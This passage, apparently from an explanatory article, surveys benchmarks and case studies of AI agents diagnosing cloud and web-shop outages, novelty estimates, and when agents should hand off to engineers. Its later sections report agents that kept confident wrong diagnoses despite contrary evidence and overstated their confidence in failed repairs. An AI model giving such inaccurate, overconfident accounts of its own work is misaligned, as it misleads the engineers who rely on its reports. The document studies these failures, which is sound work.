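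Three simple harnesses leave the model free to reason as it likes. One sends it a package of evidence in a single call, one lets it write database queries, and one is Codex. Five published agents fix part of the investigation in advance. The table shows how often each method's first answer was correct, averaged over GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, and what share of its calls to the model the program prescribes. (Codex did not run with Haiku, nor mABC with DeepSeek.)

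| Method | Calls prescribed | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0% | 77.2% |
| Database queries | 0% | 72.8% |
| Single call | 0% | 65.3% |
| Flow-of-Action | 51% | 53.3% |
| RCAgent | 35% | 49.3% |
| RCA-Agent | 29% | 43.3% |
| DecompRCA | 100% | 28.5% |
| mABC | at least 10% | 15.6% |

The best of seven methods without a language model reached 38.9 per cent, and random guessing 5.5.

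Following a procedure can keep an agent from finding the cause of a failure. In one case, customers' carts in an online shop stopped working because the inventory service had lost its connection to the programs behind it, much like the currency service in *Cloud-OpsBench*. The inventory service reported no errors because its traffic had fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to zero. The decisive evidence was in the log of the cart service, which depends on the inventory service. The line "Connection refused (inventory:9090)" appeared there 43 times before the fault and 609 times during it.

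Flow-of-Action picks a written procedure based on the type of incident. It described this one as a "microservice incident" and received a general procedure that checks abnormal metrics, then incoming requests, then traces. The procedure had no step for reading logs, so the agent never found the refused connections. It named the cart as the cause, and a built-in judge accepted the answer in the first round. The mABC agent follows calls from service to service, starting at the alert. By the minute it examined, the inventory service was no longer receiving calls, so mABC also stopped at the cart. The agent that wrote its own queries detected the cart's errors, searched the logs, found the refused connections, and then confirmed that the inventory service's traffic had collapsed. All these runs used GPT-6 Luna, so the model's ability doesn't explain the difference.

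The comparison was somewhat unfair to Flow-of-Action, which normally receives an alert that names the type of fault. Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would have given away part of the answer, and with Luna the agent fell back on the general procedure in 69 of the 90 cases. They also had to rebuild Flow-of-Action from its published description and write its twelve procedures themselves. A team whose alerts reliably identify the fault type might get better results. Flow-of-Action came first on one of the eight datasets, with 72.2 per cent against 66.7 for Codex.

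The benchmark also doesn't prove that prescribed steps cause the lower accuracy. Published agents with fewer prescribed calls weren't consistently better. The researchers acknowledge that removing the prescriptions from one agent and retesting it would settle the question. But the simple harnesses beat the published agents with all three models, and the inventory case gives a plausible reason.

### What a stronger model adds

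Bi and colleagues also ran the simple harnesses with three more models, including OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which they set to high reasoning effort.

| Model | Single call | Database queries | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60.0% | 71.1% | not run |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 57.8% | 64.4% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.6% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
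| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.4% | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2% | not run | 86.7% |

Astra was the best model when it had to answer from a single package of evidence. Inside Codex, it did no better than Sol and only about one point better than DeepSeek's model, and differences this small could be due to chance. Astra cost $1.32 per case, while DeepSeek's model cost about five cents. Greater reasoning effort raised the accuracy of Luna and Sol by only two to four points and took 1.5 to 4 times as long.

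The main benefit of a stronger model was consistency. Over three attempts at every case, Luna solved about a third of the cases in some attempts but not others, compared with 7 to 8 per cent for Sol. An engineer who gets only one answer would notice this difference more than the averages suggest.

The test gave every method some local knowledge, in the form of a current map of the system and a sample of its normal behaviour, so these results don't show that a good model needs little of it. Many of the cases also come from public demonstration applications, which don't have years of undocumented decisions behind them. Codex located 90.1 per cent of the faults in one collection of such applications and 65.5 per cent of the faults from a bank, a telecom system and a marketplace. The datasets differ in other ways too, so local knowledge may explain only part of that gap. The benchmark also measures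 only whether a method finds where a fault began, so the shop's agent could score perfectly on it and still recommend the untested standby.

### Facts without a fixed route

Experts supply both local facts and fixed procedures, but the two affect an investigation differently. An agent that knows an error counter is always noisy can discount it in any incident and keep looking. A procedure built into the harness controls what the agent sees, so when the procedure is wrong for the incident, the agent may never receive the evidence that would show that it doesn't fit.

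Bi and colleagues similarly say their results don't make expert knowledge useless, and they propose giving the model procedures as optional guidance. Anthropic's 617-line file already works roughly this way, since Claude reads it and could depart from it. But Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents follow such instructions closely, so a file can constrain them more than its author intends. A runbook for the shop should therefore include an alternative for when its usual steps don't find the cause. It might suggest checking releases, then connections, then the database, and, if none of these explains the first error, searching the logs of every affected service.

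Each fact should also carry the means of checking whether it still holds:

`Orders saved since 2.31 are unreadable in 2.30. Confirmed by payments team, 3 October. Recheck after every payment release.`

An agent that reads this in December, after four more releases, has a reason to test the claim before relying on it.

### Learning from past incidents

Keeping such facts current by hand is tedious, so researchers have built agents that learn them from their own investigations. OpsHarness (Huang and colleagues, August 2026) adds local knowledge to Codex or Claude Code. It first samples the telemetry and writes a profile of the system. After each incident, an engineer says whether the diagnosis was right and supplies the true cause. OpsHarness then compares successful and failed investigations and proposes additions, such as a useful check, a common path that faults take, or a warning about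 a misleading signal. It also stores whole investigation routes, and the agent chooses one from short summaries.

The researchers let the system learn from the first 80 per cent of cases in each dataset and tested it on the last 20 per cent. An answer had to give the faulty component and, where the dataset recorded them, the type of fault and its starting time. This requirement is stricter than RCAtlas's, so the scores aren't comparable.

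| Setup | Average of four models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| General agent alone | 36.1% | 51.2% |
| General agent with three similar past cases | 38.4% | 45.3% |
| OpsHarness before learning | 41.4% | 52.8% |
| OpsHarness after learning | 59.0% | 66.0% |

Raw records of similar cases helped a little on average and made GPT-5.5 worse. The lessons extracted from past cases were far more useful, partly because OpsHarness tests every proposed change before adopting it:

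`accept = better on the cases it came from AND no worse on other past cases`

"Better" means more accurate or cheaper, with no loss of accuracy and at most a small rise in cost. These limits matter most. For example, after the leak, the shop's agent might propose the lesson "when payments fail, blame the latest release". That would solve the case it came from but fail on an older incident in which the bank's network was down.

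Huang and colleagues also ran a version that skipped the check on other cases. By the last of twelve rounds of learning, it was right in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for a version that never learned and 83 per cent for the full system. In one round, after missing several network faults, the unchecked version gave network signals more weight and then misdiagnosed processor and memory faults it had previously got right. The full system rejected 37 per cent of proposals. Anthropic's article mentions no comparable test for the entries that Claude adds to lessons.md, although the engineers can read and edit them.

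In *OpsMem*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested another approach in July on 120 real incidents at Huawei. Before the test, they filled a long-term memory with failure patterns, cases and procedures from interviews, questionnaires and internal documents, leaving out the 120 incidents. During an investigation, the system retrieves memories that fit the evidence found so far. With the small model Qwen3.5-27B, the system identified the exact cause in 78.3 per cent of incidents, compared with 30.8 per cent without the long-term memory. The same model judged the answers, with some checking by experts.

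Most of that gain came from what people had supplied beforehand. When the researchers kept the initial memory but blocked additions, the system still reached 70.8 per cent. Learning during the test helped it solve nine more incidents out of 120. For a company that is starting out, interviewing its engineers may help more than waiting for the agent to learn.

It's much less clear that these gains carry over to new kinds of incident. Huang and colleagues found that most of the cases OpsHarness still got wrong were its first encounters with a type of fault. In their own example of success, the system ranked a failed database synchronisation third among the possible causes one day and first when the same failure returned the next. *Incident Memory* (2026) describes a related method that extracts playbooks from earlier incidents and ties each one to the cases that support it, so it is unlikely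 to offer advice about a wholly new fault.

Some lessons should still transfer, such as a warning that session counts are unreliable, which helps to rule out a false lead whatever the real fault is. Knowing how a synchronisation failure spreads helps only when synchronisation fails again. Neither OpsHarness nor OpsMem has a published score for new fault types alone. Researchers could get one by leaving all disk faults, for example, out of the learning phase and then testing the agent on them.

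## Failures unlike those seen before

An incident can be missing from an agent's records but still be covered in its language model's training data. If researchers left every disk fault out of OpsHarness's lessons, the underlying model would still almost certainly have been trained on manuals, forum posts and published postmortems that describe failing disks.

### Three meanings of novelty

People often explain an agent's failure by saying that the incident lay "outside the training distribution". In machine learning, this means that the process that supplied the training examples would almost never have supplied one like it. To use the idea in operations, someone has to decide when two incidents count as alike. Described in enough detail, every incident is new, because no two happen on the same machine in the same minute. Described loosely enough, none is, because something stopped working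 in all of them. A workable definition puts two incidents in the same type if the same kind of fault reached users by the same path and the same remedy ended it:

`type = (kind of fault, path from fault to failure, remedy)`

A type lies outside the training distribution if it occurs in operation but had almost no chance of appearing in training:

`P(type in training) ≈ 0 and P(type in operation) > 0`

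A team can apply the same definition to its own incident records instead of a model's training data. It may also find that each fault in an incident is well known, but that nobody has seen them combine in that way.

| What is new | An example at the web shop | What may still help |
|---|---|---|
| The type is new to the model | A coupon program that exists only at this shop rejects its own codes after a rare sequence of refunds | The shop's records, if it has happened there before |
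| The type is new to the organisation | A disk fails for the first time in the shop's history | The model's general knowledge of disks |
| Familiar faults combine in a new way | Declined cards leak connections just after a new setting makes checkout repeat every failed call | Knowledge of each fault, and a test of how they interact |

Outsiders can seldom verify that a type of failure is new to a model, because the companies behind the leading models don't publish all their training data. Even a complete copy would be hard to search, since a text about the same type of failure might use different words, another language or another product's name. Knowing that an incident happened after a model's training ended helps only a little, because the training data may still describe others of the same type. So when an outsider calls a failure "novel", the evidence usually shows only that it was new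 to one organisation or one test.

### How often something new turns up

A team can estimate how often it will meet something absent from its own records. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It needs only two counts:

`chance that the next incident is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once / incidents recorded`

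If the shop has recorded 200 incidents, and 30 types occur exactly once among them, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 30/200, or 15 per cent. When any one incident is removed from the records, its type is missing from the other 199 only if it occurred once, so 30 of the 200 incidents would have looked new. If the next incident resembles a random past one, it has about the same chance of looking new.

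If each incident has a 15 per cent chance of being a new type, the chance of at least one new type among the next ten is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. The 15 per cent is a rough estimate, because with so few records the true rate could easily be 10 or 20 per cent. It also depends on how finely the team divides incidents into types. If ten of the thirty types seen only once were bad releases, and the team merged them into one type, only 20 types seen once would remain, and the estimate would fall to 10 per cent.

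The rule assumes that incidents arrive independently and that each type keeps the same probability. Changes to software break both assumptions. A new payment service brings faults that earlier records could not contain, so an estimate made before its release will probably be too low. A repair can permanently remove a type that was seen once, but the type stays in the count of types seen once.

Incidents also come in bursts. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in a year of incidents at a Microsoft email service, 93.8 per cent of recurring incidents came back within 20 days. One type, in which a network problem cut off the login service, occurred 22 times in a week. If 22 of the shop's 200 incidents were such a burst, it would be fairer to count them as one. The shop would then have 179 incidents, and 31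 of them, or 17 per cent, would be of a type seen only once.

In the Microsoft data, 163 of 653 incidents, or 25 per cent, had a root-cause category that was new at the time. This share covers the whole year and is not a Good–Turing estimate, which would need the number of categories seen exactly once. If the engineers started the year with no list of categories, the share overstates the rate at the year's end, because early incidents were bound to look new.

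The 25 per cent measures novelty to the organisation. One category is a full disk, which occurred twice. The first may have been new to the team's list, but full disks are among the best-documented problems in computing. Another category is an attack that crashed programs through a remote-administration tool. Chen and colleagues report that the engineers had never seen that kind of attack and had no guide for it, though a model might have known the general technique. The two cases count equally in the 25 per cent, although a general model would probably find the full disk much easier.

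### Ninety failures on a live system

Researchers have to create unfamiliar failures before they can test agents on them. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, May 2026) contains 90 problems that run on live applications, including a hotel-booking site and a social network. Earlier benchmarks mostly introduced a single application fault into an otherwise quiet system. SREGym adds faults in the operating system, the hardware and the programs that manage the cluster, and it can start several faults in a set order. It can also add noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself.

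The agent can query metrics, logs and traces, and run commands that inspect or change the system. It first submits a diagnosis in its own words, then makes its repairs and reports when it has finished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marks the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault began, what it was and what it affected. A diagnosis needs at least seven yeses to pass. In a check of 100 diagnoses, the model's verdict matched a human expert's in 95. After the repairs, ordinary code tests whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

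Clark and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and Stratus, a research agent for operations that several of them helped build. Each agent tried every problem three times without noise and three times with noise, which consisted of two disturbances every five minutes. The table gives the success rate without noise first, then the rate with noise.

| Agent and model | Diagnosed | Repaired | Both in the same run |
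|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Diagnosis scores ranged from 38.1 to 72.6 per cent and repair scores from 40.4 to 78.5 per cent. Noise made diagnosis worse for all four pairs, because the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the failure. In one problem, someone had set a wrong password on a database, and the program that used it kept crashing. The agents often blamed a shortage of memory, even though they had seen the program reach the database and then fail to connect properly, which fits a rejected password and not a lack of memory. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times and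 still blamed memory.

### Failures with more than one part

SREGym contains three kinds of compound failure, including concurrent and correlated failures. In a concurrent failure, independent faults happen at the same time. In one test problem, a monitoring program can't start and a service that customers need has the wrong network port. The agent has to recognize that the faults are separate and that the port matters more, because customers don't notice the missing monitor. The overlapping faults in *SRE-Marathon* were also concurrent. In a correlated failure, several components fail together because they share a cause, so the agent has to trace many symptoms back to one fault.

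A metastable failure continues after the event that set it off has ended. In SREGym's version, one part of the hotel-booking site calls another through gRPC, a common system for calls between programs. The failure develops in five steps.

1. The caller waits only 50 milliseconds for an answer. If none arrives, it tries again, up to 30 times.
2. Simulated customers send 3,000 requests a second. The site copes, but it has little capacity to spare.
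3. Another task briefly occupies the processors. Answers now take longer than 50 milliseconds, so callers give up and repeat their calls.
4. The repeated calls add to the load. If every request used all its retries, 3,000 requests would become 93,000 calls a second (3,000 × 31), and almost no answer would arrive in time.
5. The other task ends and the processors are free for the site again, but the repeated calls alone now keep answers slow, and slow answers cause more repeated calls.

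An engineer who arrives after step 5 finds a busy system and no sign of the task that started the trouble. Adding servers might help, but they are needed because of the retry setting. The failure resembles the lost cache at Anthropic, which also looked like a rush of customers.

Each of Clark and colleagues' metastable problems combines a bad application setting with a limit on processing power or memory. The limit produces no errors or failed traces, so an agent can find it only by reading the configuration. To fix the problem fully, the agent must correct the setting, remove the limit and restart the application to clear the accumulated work.

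The agents reliably found the bad setting but almost never the limit. Codex found the limit in one run but then dismissed the setting as a side effect. No agent explained how the two interacted. In some runs, the agent still repaired the system by correcting the setting and restarting the affected services, which was enough to clear the extra traffic.

In another metastable problem, a setting made every program clear unused memory far too often. One agent never looked at that setting. It saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services and noticed that the second service did its own work in microseconds. It wrongly concluded that someone had installed a rule delaying network traffic by about 150 milliseconds in each direction, and proposed removing it. Engineers mostly use such rules to imitate slow networks in tests. The agent may have matched the delay to the kind of fault that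 benchmarks usually contain, but one run isn't enough to establish that.

### The drop on new problems

Clark and colleagues divide the problems into 34 from earlier benchmarks, 43 that apply similar faults to other programs, and 13 with faults or failure modes that the earlier benchmarks lacked. The 34 are mostly single faults in applications, and the 13 include the hardware and metastable failures. Clark and colleagues do not publish success rates for each layer of the system. This table shows how often an agent both diagnosed and repaired the failure for each group, again without noise and then with it.

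| Agent and model | From earlier benchmarks | Similar faults elsewhere | New to benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% / 52.0% | 70.5% / 56.6% | 28.2% / 48.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% / 45.1% | 58.9% / 44.2% | 17.9% / 10.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% / 51.0% | 61.2% / 50.4% | 15.4% / 17.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% / 27.5% | 32.6% / 30.2% | 10.3% / 12.8% |

Without noise, the rates of the three stronger pairs were 33 to 46 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the earlier ones. Moving a familiar kind of fault to another program made little difference, and Claude Code and Codex did slightly better in the other program. These agents were evidently not just recalling answers to particular published problems.

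Claude Code's results make the drop harder to interpret. With noise, it solved 48.7 per cent of the new problems, more than without noise and close to its 52.0 per cent on the earlier ones. Noise should not make a failure easier to solve, so chance probably plays a large part. Thirteen problems with three runs each give only 39 runs per condition, and Claude Code succeeded in 19 with noise and 11 without.

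Claude Code's repairs also held up better than its diagnoses. Without noise, it repaired 74.4 per cent of the new failures, compared with 71.6 per cent of the earlier ones, while its diagnosis rate fell from 74.5 to 38.5 per cent. Codex and Stratus got worse at both. An agent can therefore repair an unfamiliar failure without correctly explaining it. This restores service for the shop's customers, but the shop's engineers would not know what to change afterwards.

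### Hard problems and new problems

The models may have seen problems like these 13 in training, even though no earlier benchmark included them, so the drop doesn't necessarily measure how the models perform outside their training distribution.

In SREGym, a damaged disk returns occasional errors when a program reads a file, and the databases on that machine crash with the message "input/output error". In nine runs without noise, no agent's diagnosis scored above 0.22 out of 1, and none identified the kind of fault. The agents blamed dropped connections, too much customer traffic, or an application that handled errors badly. No agent proposed reading the operating system's hardware messages or running a disk check, which Clark and colleagues call standard responses.

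Clark and colleagues cite a 2007 analysis of failing disk sectors and a 2021 paper on metastable failures, and the models' training data very likely covered both problems. The difficulty seems to have been in connecting a database's crash to a disk several layers below it, or in combining two causes when one already looked sufficient. Engineers who know disks well can make the same mistake when they are tired.

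To isolate the effect of novelty, researchers would need pairs of equally hard failures, only one of which appeared in the model's training data. They could invent a small database with its own manual, error messages and rules, then compare how well an agent debugs equivalent faults in that database and an ordinary one. The agent would get the manual for each database, so a difference in performance would come from training rather than a lack of documentation.

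SREGym's new problems will also become familiar over time. Its code is public, and Clark and colleagues plan to turn it into an environment for training agents by trial and error. The makers of two commercial products, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0, have already reported results on it. An agent that scores well on its metastable failures next year may have learned how such failures work or simply practised on the same problems.

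The benchmark's largest application has about 40 services, whereas big companies run thousands. The test covered only four pairs of agent and model, and all three models now have successors, so the rates are weak evidence of how well the best agents of October 2026 perform.

### What real incident reports can test

Using real incidents seems to avoid the problem of researcher-designed faults. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that revealed the cause, had GPT-4.1 shorten the rest, and asked eight models to state the cause and the remedy.

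The scores look very low. Tran and colleagues used BLEU-4, which scores an answer from 0 to 100 based on the sequences of up to four words it shares with the engineers' own text. The best average for a model's top-ranked explanation of the cause was 3.08, by GPT-4.1 on Google Workspace. On GitHub's reports, every model scored below 1.3.

This is very weak evidence of whether the explanations were right. "A faulty settings update" and "a bad configuration change" mean the same thing but share only the word "a". A second measure uses a language model's representation of the words to compare meaning. On this measure, all eight models scored between 77 and just over 82 on every company's reports, and GPT-5.2 scored below the older GPT-4.1 each time. The measure barely separates small models from large ones, so it can't be tracking the quality of their diagnoses closely. Tran and colleagues acknowledge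 that neither kind of score always captures whether the stated cause is correct.

The models also had almost no evidence to investigate. In one case, the summary said that Gmail had delivered mail late around the world on 27 April 2022. According to Google's report, engineers had caused the delay with a configuration change that altered how Gmail manages its traffic. No engineer could have worked out that cause from the summary without logs or a list of changes, so the missing evidence severely limited how well the models could do.

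The test also does not show how models handle new types of failure. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 similar past incidents as examples, they drew them from 70 per cent of each company's reports and tested on the other 30 per cent, so the same type of failure could appear in both. The reports were also public, some for years, so the models may have been trained on them. A better test would keep whole types of failure out of the examples, use unpublished incidents, and let the agent query telemetry from the day of the incident.

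### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Human engineers also misread unfamiliar failures. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's network, which carries a large part of the web's traffic, began returning error pages. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day. Although the account is the company's own, it includes the mistakes its engineers made.

One of Cloudflare's services estimates whether a request comes from a person or a bot. It relies on a file of "features", the traits it examines in each request. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database so that accounts could see more of its tables. The query did not specify which set of tables to read, so it now returned many features twice. The program that reads the file had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the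 limit, and the program crashed on machines across the network.

The symptoms did not look like that. Engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, so the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database. Every five minutes the network might receive a good file or a bad one, so it repeatedly failed and recovered. An internal fault rarely repairs itself like this. Then Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it runs on another company's equipment. This was a coincidence, but it made some engineers think that someone was attacking both, and in their chat they wondered whether a recent series of very large attacks was continuing.

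Errors reached customers at 11:28, according to Cloudflare's timeline. From 11:32 to 13:05 the team investigated Workers KV, a storage service that was failing only because it depended on the crashing program. They tried redirecting traffic and limiting some accounts. At 13:05 they routed Workers KV around the program, which reduced the damage, and by 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was responsible. Using an older copy of the file, they had most traffic flowing again by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06.

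The team took two hours and nine minutes after the first errors to find the right cause. They spent much of that time investigating a service that was only affected by a failure elsewhere, like an agent that blames checkout for a fault in payment. Duplicate query results, oversized files and program crashes are all common faults. The way one led to another was new, and it made an internal error start and stop as an attack might.

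Cloudflare's engineers chose the explanation that their recent experience made likely, and a memory of past incidents could push an agent the same way. The system that Chen and colleagues built at Microsoft finds earlier cases to show its model by multiplying two terms, one for how similar the diagnostic texts are and one for how recent the case is:

`similarity = 1 / (1 + distance between texts) × e^(−0.3 × days apart)`

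If two past incidents match the present one equally well, one from yesterday gets a weight of 0.74 and one from 20 days ago gets 0.002. This weighting is sensible when most repeats come within 20 days, but on 18 November it would have favoured the recent attacks if their records resembled the outage. The system draws its examples from different categories, so it would also have shown the model other possibilities.

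One clue, the network changing state every five minutes, pointed away from an attack. An engineer or an agent could have listed all the jobs that ran on that schedule, though this is easier to see in hindsight. An agent that suggests listing them today may have read Cloudflare's account, so its success would no longer show how it handles an unfamiliar failure.

### From a server error to a fraud scheme

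Claude's investigation on New Year's Eve 2025, which Palcuie described in his talk, is the best evidence among the cases so far that an agent can do more than match an incident to patterns it already knows, which sceptics sometimes deny. The steps Claude took matter more here than the result.

Claude had traced the server errors to the code that processes images, and Palcuie says he would have stopped there. But the code had been live for weeks without causing these errors, so Claude looked for what was different that night.

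The failing requests all carried the same number of images, so Claude looked into who was sending them. The senders were part of a large batch of new accounts, most of them still idle. The accounts shared an email provider and an address pattern, and had signed up at about nine a minute, so Claude concluded this was fraud.

No runbook for server errors would have led there. Claude first asked what had failed, then why it had failed that night, and then who was behind it. If "matching patterns" means finding a stored incident with the same symptom and applying its remedy, this case contradicts the claim.

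The incident supports a weaker version of the claim. Many public documents describe how fraudsters register accounts in bulk with similar addresses, and bugs that appear only with a particular number of items are also familiar. The incident combined these known patterns in a new way, and Claude may have recognised each one and connected them. This doesn't show that a model can work out a mechanism that nobody has written about, and outsiders could not confirm such a case without the model's training data.

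The evidence is also thin. Palcuie works for the company that makes Claude, and he chose the story because it had astonished him. He doesn't say which version of Claude investigated or report a verdict from the colleagues who handle account abuse. The same talk includes the lost cache case, where Claude settled on the familiar explanation every time.

Experienced people also rely heavily on patterns. Palcuie says that senior responders aren't smarter than others but have been "burnt before". It would be odd to fault a model for the pattern matching we value in engineers. It is more useful to ask what an agent does when the nearest pattern doesn't fit.

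Clark and colleagues found that agents that misdiagnosed a failure still repaired it in 22 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the agent and the noise. In some cases, the agent had matched a known symptom to a known repair that happened to work. In others, it saw that the failure persisted, gave up its explanation and tried a new one. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one.

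In both the fraud case and the case of the database with the wrong password, the first explanation left some of the evidence unexplained. In the fraud case, a bug in old code did not explain why the errors began that night, and Claude followed up that discrepancy. In the database case, a shortage of memory did not explain why the program could reach the database but not use it. The agents in SREGym often noticed this but kept their answer.

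## Recognising the limit and handing over

The agents in *SREGym* that blamed a shortage of memory had already seen evidence against that explanation. If they had reported the mismatch, an engineer could have started from there. When an agent admits that it has failed, the team loses little more than the time the agent used, but a confident wrong answer also wastes the time people spend following it.

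Suppose that at 14:26 the web shop's agent can't tell whether the release or the banner caused the errors. If it reports this, the engineer starts with two suspects and a list of completed checks. If it reports that the banner is the cause, someone removes the banner, waits ten minutes for the error rate to fall, and, when it doesn't, starts again at about 14:40 with less trust in the agent.

### Three reasons to stop

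"I need help" can mean three different things, and each calls for a different kind of help.

| What the agent has to report | An example at the shop | How to confirm it | Who can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| I cannot see enough | Nobody kept the trace of a double payment | Compare what the tools return with what the question needs | Someone with access to other data |
| I may not do this | The system refuses the rollback | Read the error message | Whoever holds or grants the right |
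| I am not sure what this is | Two explanations fit the evidence, or none does | Test the explanations | An engineer who knows the system |

Ordinary code can detect an explicit refusal and many kinds of missing data. But a doubtful explanation produces no error message, so the harness has to rely largely on the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right.

An agent must comply with a refusal, however confident it is. When an action is allowed, whether to take it depends on how likely the agent is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

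### When asking is worth the delay

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's planned action is right, *H* the extra minutes of outage if it is wrong, and *D* the minutes lost by asking a person. Acting at once costs nothing extra if the action is right and *H* if it is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − *p*) × *H*. Asking costs *D*. The agent should therefore ask when

`(1 − p) × H > D, which means p < 1 − D/H`

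If a wrong action wastes 120 minutes and asking takes 12, an agent should act only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right (1 − 12/120). At 85 per cent, acting would lose 18 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. At 95 per cent the average loss falls to 6 minutes, which is less than the time needed to ask, so it should act.

| Situation | D | H | Ask if the chance of being right is below |
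|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback by day | 12 | 120 | 90% |
| Rollback at night, with the engineer asleep | 30 | 120 | 75% |
| Restoring an old backup at night, which erases orders | 30 | 2,400 | 98.75% |
| Restarting one of ten identical copies by day | 12 | 5 | Never |

The night-time threshold of 75 per cent may be too low, because a mistake can also last longer when everyone is asleep. If a bad rollback at 02:26 goes unnoticed until 07:00, *H* is 274 minutes and the threshold rises to 89 per cent. An agent can keep *H* smaller by checking the result of its action and waking someone if the action fails.

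For an irreversible action, *H* may have no sensible value in minutes. If the shop loses its only copy of its orders, the damage can't be expressed as a length of outage. As *H* grows, the threshold approaches 100 per cent, so in practice the agent should always ask before taking such an action.

This is the same calculation that owners can use to grant a right in advance, with *H* measured from the moment when a correct action could have ended the outage. It also assumes that the person asked will make the right decision. If that happens with probability *q*, the threshold becomes

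`p < q − D/H`

With an engineer who is right 95 per cent of the time, the daytime threshold drops from 90 to 85 per cent.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) develops a more complex rule, in which a model keeps updating its estimate of how likely it is to eventually succeed and hands over to a stronger model when that looks worthwhile. The rule behaved as predicted in simulations, but it failed when the model's estimates were poorly calibrated. The paper leaves open whether the signals from real models are good enough.

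### Whether stated confidence matches results

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. If a calibrated model gives a hundred diagnoses, each with 80 per cent confidence, about eighty are correct.

Coding agents fall well short of this. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 programming tasks, and a second agent running on the same model then estimated the chance that each finished repair worked. The last column of the table gives the chance that a successful repair received a higher estimate than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

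| Model | Average estimate | Repairs that worked | Telling success from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

When Gemini was nearly 100 per cent confident, its repairs worked only about a fifth of the time. An operations agent this overconfident would seldom ask for help, even though acting would lose 96 minutes on average (0.8 × 120) and asking would take 12.

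Owners can use past results to correct the average error in an agent's confidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a statistical adjustment reduced the typical gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to one. But the model could barely distinguish its good repairs from its bad ones, so most adjusted estimates would be close to 35 per cent, and the rule would send almost everything to a person.

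Telling the reviewing agent to search for bugs before giving an estimate helped Claude more. The gap fell from 37 to 24 points, and the figure in the last column rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though that rise could be due to chance. Asking for estimates during the work was less useful. Claude's confidence fell in 97 per cent of runs, and it fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that several leading models learned to reduce their overconfidence, but none eliminated it. On tasks with several steps, reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting their own success.

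Unfamiliar failures make calibration harder because owners can check the agent's confidence only against past incidents. Suppose 15 per cent of the shop's incidents are of a new type, as in the earlier estimate. The agent is right about 97 per cent of the familiar ones and 50 per cent of the new ones, and states 90 per cent confidence every time. It looks well calibrated because it is right in about 90 per cent of cases overall (0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.50). But if it acts on a new type of incident, it loses 60 minutes on average, when asking would have taken 12.

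Kaddour and colleagues didn't test this, since they used coding tasks and didn't compare familiar with unfamiliar ones. In the *SREGym* tests without noise, Claude Code correctly diagnosed problems new to benchmarks about half as often as earlier ones, so a calibrated agent would have to be about half as confident in its diagnoses of the new problems.

The shop could rely less on the model's estimate by making the agent ask whenever no past incident matches the current one. This would catch the first disk failure in the shop's history, but not a new failure that looks like an old one, as Cloudflare's looked like an attack.

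### Forty-two undetermined cases

*RCAtlas*, the benchmark in which Bi and colleagues compared simple harnesses with published diagnostic agents, reports in an appendix that the agent mABC declared the cause undetermined in 42 of 89 cases when running on GPT-6 Luna. Running on Claude Haiku 5.5, the same agent gave an answer in 85 of 90 cases.

The extra answers were mostly wrong. The published accuracies imply that mABC gave 10 correct answers with Luna and 18 with Haiku.

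| mABC running on | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 47 | 10 | 37 | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 85 | 18 | 67 | 21% |

Haiku gave 38 more answers than Luna, with eight more correct diagnoses and thirty more wrong ones. Luna avoided many mistakes by declining to answer, but the answers it gave were no more reliable than Haiku's. Because the models differ, the comparison can't show how Luna would have done if it had answered every case.

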